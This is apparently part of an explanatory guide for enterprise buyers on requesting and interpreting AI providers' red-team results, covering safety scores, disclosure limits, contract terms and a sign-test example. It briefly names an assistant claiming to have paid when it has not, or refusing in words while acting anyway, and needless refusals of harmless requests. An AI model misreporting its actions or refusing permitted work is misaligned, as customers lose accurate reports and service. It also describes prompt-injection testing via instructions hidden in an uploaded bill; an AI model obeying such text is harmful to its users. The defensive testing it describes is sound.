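The dashboard also lets readers decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. If s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight the reader chooses, the formula is:

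score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

If two models both have a safety score of 70, but one has a capability score of 20 and the other 58, they tie when the capability weight w is 0. At w = 0.5, the weaker model scores about 75 and the stronger one about 54, because a failure by a more capable model could do more damage. At w = 1, the safety score has no effect and the least capable model scores highest. A customer comparing safeguards should set w to 0 and consider capability separately.

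Index scores can differ sharply from the results of tests that search for jailbreaks. In the published overview, xAI scores 71.2 for cyber offence, slightly above OpenAI's 67.9. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards cost an estimated $24 to break, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The index combines results for a company's models and mostly uses reworded requests, while FAR.AI attacked each company's flagship with jailbreaks. A high index score is therefore evidence that a company's models behave steadily under ordinary variation, but little evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker.

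The index has an advantage over a system card because its code, data and results are public, so anyone who thinks a benchmark belongs in another category can move it and recalculate the scores. But an outsider can't produce everything a Model Report contains, such as the developer's own account of how it chose and tested its safeguards. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index doesn't measure legal compliance and covers some risks less thoroughly than others. Readers may miss such limits. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent.

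## What can an enterprise customer reasonably ask for?

Most business customers have no legal right to see a provider's red-team results, so they have to ask. A request is reasonable if the answer would change a decision, the provider already has the information, and sharing it wouldn't help attackers.

Before asking a provider a question, a customer can write down what it would do with each possible answer, to check whether the answer would change its decision. A hospital might choose a different model if it learned that one refuses 30% of harmless medical questions, so the refusal rate is worth asking about. If the hospital would sign the contract whatever the rate, it can leave the question out.

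A provider that tested its model before release already knows which version it tested, how many attempts the testers were allowed and what they found, so it can share this with little extra work. A customer who wants a new red-team exercise should expect to pay for it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of the agency's contract clause, mostly limited its requests to what contractors already had, asking for "existing commercial documentation". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, asks suppliers in its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) whether it can request further safety evaluations and how long they would take. That is also reasonable, because the supplier only has to say whether it offers the service.

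Some information is useful to both customers and attackers. An overall failure rate gives an attacker little help, while an attacker could use a working jailbreak the same day. Failure rates for each topic and language fall in between. They would help a company with customers in India choose a model, but they would also show an attacker which topics and languages to try first. A provider can reasonably share these rates only under a confidentiality agreement.

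### How much to ask, and whom

The number of questions a customer asks a supplier should depend on what could go wrong. FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide*, written by and for financial firms, has a bank rate its planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas: the use case, integration with the business, confidential data, resilience and exposure. The highest rating decides which of three questionnaires the supplier gets. A research experiment gets the shortest, and a chatbot that writes to customers gets the longest even if it handles no confidential data. This rule is sensible because a low risk in one area doesn't make up for a high risk in another. But the guide dates from February 2024 and has no separate category for red teaming, so a bank using it today would need to add its own questions.

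The same is probably true of longer questionnaires. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) helps organisations assess their own controls for governance, security, privacy and resilience. It has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review (2026). A provider can answer a standard questionnaire once and send it to every customer. The customer can then spend its time on a dozen questions about refusals and jailbreaks.

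Several companies may share responsibility for one product. Crowell & Moring lists four roles that GSA defined in its June draft. The developer trains the model, the operator hosts it, and the integrator adapts it with system prompts, data sources and guardrails. The service provider delivers the finished product. One company can fill more than one role.

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service assistant from a software company that uses another company's model. The model's developer knows how the model behaved under attack but has probably never seen the software company's system prompt, and the software company may never have attacked the model at all. The bank should therefore ask who, if anyone, has tested the model with that prompt. If nobody has, the bank needs to arrange a test itself or make one a condition of the sale.

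### What to share, and with whom

Any customer can ask for the usage policy, the system card, the exact model version on sale, and a list of the filters active in the product. It can also ask whether outsiders tested the model and who paid them, how often the model refuses harmless requests, how the provider announces changes, and where to report a jailbreak. A provider can write these answers once and give them to everyone, so a small customer isn't asking for special treatment.

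Other requests are more suitable under a confidentiality agreement or a large contract, because answering them takes staff time or could help attackers if the answers became public. These include requests for failure rates by topic and language, the judge's error rates, a summary of open findings, retest results, a redacted report from outside testers, early access to new versions and permission to attack the product. A small business may lack the bargaining power to get these alone, but several could ask together through a trade association.

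A provider may properly withhold three kinds of material even from a large customer under a confidentiality agreement. It can offer something else in each case:

| Withheld material | Reason to withhold it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Live attack prompts | Anyone who obtained them could use them | A description of the kind of attack and how often it worked, or supervised reading |
| Classifier thresholds | An attacker could work out how far to disguise a request | The share of harmful requests that get through and of harmless ones that the classifier blocks |
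| Details of unrepaired findings | They show where the product is open to attack | The number, severity and expected repair dates, with a letter from an outside tester |

A summary is the easiest substitute to provide, but the provider decides what to leave out. A letter from an outside tester is better evidence. The tester should state which model version was tested, when, how many attempts were allowed and which safeguards were active, and should also say whether the provider's summary is accurate and who paid for the work. The provider usually pays, so a conflict of interest remains.

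In supervised reading, the customer's specialist reads the full report at the provider's office or in a secure online room, without making copies. The specialist can then check whether the failures were serious and whether the judge's labels look right. This is the strongest of the three substitutes, but it requires expertise from the customer and time from the provider. It makes sense for a hospital group or a large bank, but rarely for a firm that wants help with marketing emails.

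Government contracting has a similar substitute. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that GSA's June draft let a contractor rely on signed statements from its suppliers instead of putting every requirement into their contracts. They warn that this depends heavily on the suppliers' accuracy. A private customer can reduce the risk by making the supplier liable for a false statement.

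### The request list

The list below covers what a customer needs to interpret a red-team result. The answers are made up.

| Ask for | Why it matters | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Results for one version may not apply to the next | "We test all our models." | The exact version on sale, the test dates and every change since |
| Scope | The provider may not have tested the harms that worry the customer | "We test for harmful content." | A list of harms, the number of requests on each and the rule for what counts as a failure |
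| Active safeguards | The customer may be buying a different configuration | "We tested our full safety system." | The filters, system prompt and reasoning setting used, and how they differ from the customer's |
| Attackers and budget | Finding no jailbreak means little after a short search | "Experts couldn't break it." | Six outside specialists spent 40 hours each and adapted their attacks; the provider paid them |
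| Judge validation | A poor judge can hide failures or invent them | "We use an advanced AI judge." | People labelled 300 of this model's responses; the judge missed 8% of the harmful ones and flagged 3% of the harmless ones |
| Intervals | Chance can make one model look safer than another | "The failure rate is 1.4%." | 14 failures on 1,000 separate requests, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2.3% |
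| Over-refusal | A model that refuses everything looks safe | "It refuses 99% of harmful requests." | The same figure, with the refusal rate for harmless requests on the same topics |
| Languages and turns | Safeguards may weaken in other languages or long conversations | "We ran 5,000 prompts." | Separate rates for single messages and ten-turn conversations in each language the customer needs |
| Open findings | The customer may need extra protection until the repair | "We know of no critical issues." | Two open findings of medium severity, their general type, and the temporary protection in place |
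| Retests | A repair may stop only the reported prompt | "We resolved all findings." | Outside testers tried new variants; success fell from 60% to 5%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 3% |
| Changes and incidents | An update can weaken safeguards without the customer noticing | "We may update the service at any time." | Notice before a new version, within 7 days of finding weaker safeguards and within 72 hours of an incident |
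| Permission to test | Usage policies usually forbid attacks, and the provider may suspend the account | "Our tests make yours unnecessary." | Written permission that names the accounts, dates, topics and limits |

A weak answer may be true, but the salesperson may also not know the details, so it is worth asking again and requesting someone from the safety team. "We haven't measured that" is better than a vague assurance, because the customer then knows what it has to test itself.

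The ACLU's questionnaire covers several of these points. It includes a request for copies of any red-team analyses, or an explanation of why the supplier can't provide them. For evaluations of bias and other risks, it also has questions about who did the work, whether they had financial ties to the supplier, when they did it, which measures and data they used, and what the supplier changed as a result. The answer to the last question is especially useful because it shows whether anyone acted on the findings. A separate question covers only whether the system has been red-teamed. A supplier could truthfully answer "yes" after one afternoon of testing, so a customer borrowing from this questionnaire should add questions about the attempt budget and the judge's errors.

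Customers can also ask for more detailed results than a single failure rate. Conley and Chang recommend that companies publish attack success rates for each type of strategy with every release. They also want a person to review any model whose success rates for single messages and conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of their 15 models exceeded that limit. The rule is useful for deciding when to ask further questions, but customers still need the rates themselves, because the rule would require a review of a model with rates of 2% and 18% but not one with rates of 60% and 70%.

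Conley and Chang also think providers should document how settings affect safety. A customer could ask, for example, whether switching off reasoning to save money makes jailbreaks more likely. The customer also needs this information after the purchase, because its engineers may change the setting without realising it affects refusals.

Asking about safeguards is especially important if the product uses an open-weight model. In Oathout and colleagues' September 2026 cyber misuse test, the open-weight model with the most violations gave usable offensive help on 44% of prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The test used only single messages, but the gap is large enough to matter to a buyer. A company building on an open-weight model should be able to say which safeguards it has added and how it tested them.

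### What certificates leave out

Many providers will answer a question about red teaming with a security certificate or an audit report. The most common are SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality, and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer standard for managing AI.

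A SOC 2 report can help a customer judge whether a provider protects stored conversations, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor has examined how the provider manages its AI work. But none of the three documents sets a maximum failure rate for jailbreaks, so a provider could have all of them and still sell a model that gives harmful help in half of all conversations under attack. Walturn's *Vendor Due Diligence for AI Tools* likewise says that SOC 2 gives no assurance about how a model behaves when it makes an error. That is only a company blog post, but the limit follows from what the auditors examine.

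The Cloud Security Alliance recommends annual independent assessments and alignment with both ISO standards. It recommends adversarial testing only "where applicable", so a provider could follow this advice and still have an assessment that included no attacks on the model. The customer should therefore ask for the scope of the assessment. If it covers the company's procedures but not the model's responses, the certificate provides no evidence about refusals.

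### Contract terms and permission to test

A provider's answers before a sale describe the product at that time. To keep that information current, a customer needs contract terms that require updates, and it can adapt wording from GSA's drafts. GSA has since revised the clause, so the drafts are more useful as models for a private contract than as a guide to current federal terms.

To support the government's right to test the model, the March draft required the contractor to supply tools for running the tests. It also treated the test questions as the government's own data, which the contractor could not use for training. A private customer would need to add permission for people to attack the product by hand, because the draft covered only automated assessments.

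Under the draft, contractors would also make a reasonable effort to offer a new model alongside the old one before the switch, for 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Without this overlap, a customer may not discover that safeguards have weakened until its users have moved to the new version. The overlap is probably the term in the draft that private customers would find most useful.

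A notice of weakened safeguards is of little use if it mentions only "improvements". The March draft required the contractor to describe the change, its purpose, how the change had been evaluated and any new trade-offs. Letson and colleagues report that the June version also required the contractor to describe the steps available for repair or for undoing the change. The March draft required the contractor to explain, after a security incident, what had happened, which data might be affected, when a full fix was due and how it would prevent a repeat. The contractor also had to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

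Both drafts barred a model from refusing a request on the basis of the contractor's discretionary policies, although neither required retraining. This term is riskier to copy, because a chatbot open to the public needs many of those refusals and the business may not know which ones it has given up. A business frustrated by over-refusal would do better to ask for a lower refusal rate on a stated set of harmless requests.

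Permission to test should be in writing and should settle these points:

- which accounts the testers will use, and on which dates
- which topics and kinds of attack the provider allows, and how many requests
- whether the normal filters and account monitoring stay on
- a promise not to suspend the accounts or treat the test as a breach of contract
- who may read the responses, and how long each side keeps them
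- how the customer reports a jailbreak, and whether it may warn others

A provider may exclude some topics from the test, such as instructions for biological weapons. Few customers need to test these themselves, and those who want evidence can ask for a letter from a specialist tester. If the provider switches off account bans during the test, the customer should record this, because a real attacker would face that safeguard.

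### Providers' objections

Providers and contractors have practical objections to many of these requests. Most of the published objections concern GSA's June draft, which was more demanding than a typical private contract.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies, argues that undisclosed tests make contracts more expensive, because a supplier that can't tell how a customer will judge its model has to charge for the risk of failing. The association accepts that a customer may want to keep the exact tests secret so that suppliers don't build a model just to pass them. It proposes that the parties settle on a general description of the tests when they sign. This seems a fair compromise for private contracts too. The customer could tell the provider the topics, the scoring rule and the pass mark, and keep the requests to itself. It should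 also give the provider a set time to fix a failure before ending the contract.

The association also calls the duty to report every "material change" technically infeasible. The June draft defined the term as any modification that "could" affect trustworthiness, security or operational integrity, which almost any software update could do. Large systems can change many times a day, so a customer might receive hundreds of notices and miss the important one. A narrower definition would help both sides. The contract could require notice only when the provider replaces the model, changes a filter's rules or system prompt, or sees a failure rate rise by an agreed amount in its own regression tests.

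In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues that contractors that build on someone else's model can't guarantee what only its developer controls, or hand over information that the developer won't share. The coalition, whose members sell to the government, asks that contractors only have to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get such information, and that they not be liable when the developer refuses. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance duties.

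The coalition is right that a contractor can't disclose what it doesn't know. But the contractor completely controls its own system prompt, filters and tests, so a customer shouldn't accept that reason for withholding information about them. When the developer won't answer, the contractor should say so and list what is missing. The customer can then test the undisclosed parts itself or choose a supplier with better access.

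A provider has good reason to keep its source code, model weights and classifier thresholds secret, but nothing on the request list requires them. It may also worry that a rival will see its failure rates, but a confidentiality agreement can address that. Misuse is the more serious concern, because someone could steal any copy of a full red-team report, and a provider with thousands of business customers can't check how well each one protects it. Supervised reading and redacted summaries are therefore better than sending the complete report to everyone who signs an agreement.

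Providers can also use secrecy to hide bad results. A customer can't rule this out, but it can ask the provider to list what it has withheld and give a reason for each item. It is hard to see how refusing to give even the number of open findings would protect the public from attackers.

### What remains for the customer to test

Even a provider that answers every question well can't tell a customer how the model will behave with the customer's own prompts, data and tools. Outside comparisons don't show this either. Artificial Analysis, for example, has put off covering malicious tool calls until a future version of its safety index.

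An insurer might build an assistant that helps customers with claims, with a system prompt, access to policy records and a tool that can approve small payments. The insurer can test the prompt by running the same requests with and without it. The prompt may make the model refuse legitimate questions, such as those about a house fire, or make it so compliant that it explains how to exaggerate a claim.

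To test whether the data is protected, the insurer should fill a copy of the system with made-up customers and try to read one customer's records from another's account. Testers can also hide instructions in an uploaded repair bill to see whether the assistant follows them. To test the payment tool, they need a dummy payment system that records every attempt. They have to check that record as well as the assistant's reply, because the assistant might refuse in words but send the money anyway, or claim to have paid when it hasn't.

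Oathout and colleagues recommend the same approach for cyber misuse. They test the model as an agent that writes and runs code, then ask experts whether the result is dangerous. The insurer could also use their two-part severity rating to distinguish an unauthorised payment of $20 to the tester's own account from a payment to a stranger who controls the amount.

The insurer will also want to know which layer stopped each request. ACLU asks suppliers whether it can export the system's logs and filter prompts before they reach the supplier, and both would be useful to the insurer. If the logs show that the provider's filter blocked a harmless question, the insurer can report the error, and if the insurer's own system prompt caused the refusal, it can rewrite the prompt the same day.

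### A before-and-after test

The customer can save its requests and repeat them whenever the provider offers a new version. Suppose the insurer has 60 requests. Some are harmful and the assistant should refuse them, while the rest are harmless and it should answer. A harmful answer and a needless refusal both count as failures. The insurer runs all 60 on the old and new versions under the same settings and gets these results:

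| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 45 | 9 |
| **Old version fails** | 2 | 4 |

Failures have risen from 6 to 13, but some of the changes might have happened without an update, because models sometimes answer the same request differently by chance.

The two-sided sign test estimates how surprising the result would be if the update had made no difference. It uses only the 11 requests whose result changed. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a new pass as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, is:

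2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2^11 = 134 / 2,048 ≈ 0.07

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1 or 2 new passes among 11 changes, and the 2 in front covers the opposite case, in which the new version does better. A split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time by chance. That is above the usual 5% limit, so the insurer hasn't shown that the new version is worse, but 60 requests are also too few to show that it is safe to adopt. The best response is to extend the test before deciding.

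The extension should use new requests of the same kinds, and the insurer should fix their number in advance. Adding requests until the figure dropped below 5% would make a false alarm more likely. Another 60 requests would probably not be enough, since a second split of 9 to 2 would again give 0.07. With 120 new requests and the same rates of change, the insurer could expect about 18 new failures and 4 new passes. The test on those requests alone would then give about 0.004, which would be strong evidence that the new version is worse. If the rates are that different, a test of this size would give a figure below 5% about four times in five.

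The way the insurer chose the original 60 requests also affects the comparison. If it had kept only requests that the old version once passed and reused those results, random variation in the responses could only appear as new failures, and the new version would look worse even if nothing had changed. The insurer avoids this by running both versions again, ideally several times per request.

People should read all 11 changed pairs of responses, because a mistake by the judge could easily alter the result. They should also separate needless refusals from harmful answers. Nine needless refusals would annoy customers, but the insurer might be able to fix them by changing its system prompt, whereas nine harmful answers would be a reason to stay on the old version and send the examples to the provider.

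A sample of 60 requests is too small to detect a slight decline, because one changed result moves the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if failures rise by 3 percentage points in its weakest areas, but they used about 2,000 single-message prompts per model.

A single failure can also be severe enough to justify postponing the update before the statistics are conclusive. If one of the nine new failures is a payment to a stranger, and the testers can reproduce it, the insurer shouldn't wait for another 120 requests. A contract that keeps the old version available for 30 days would give the insurer time to report the problem and test the repair.
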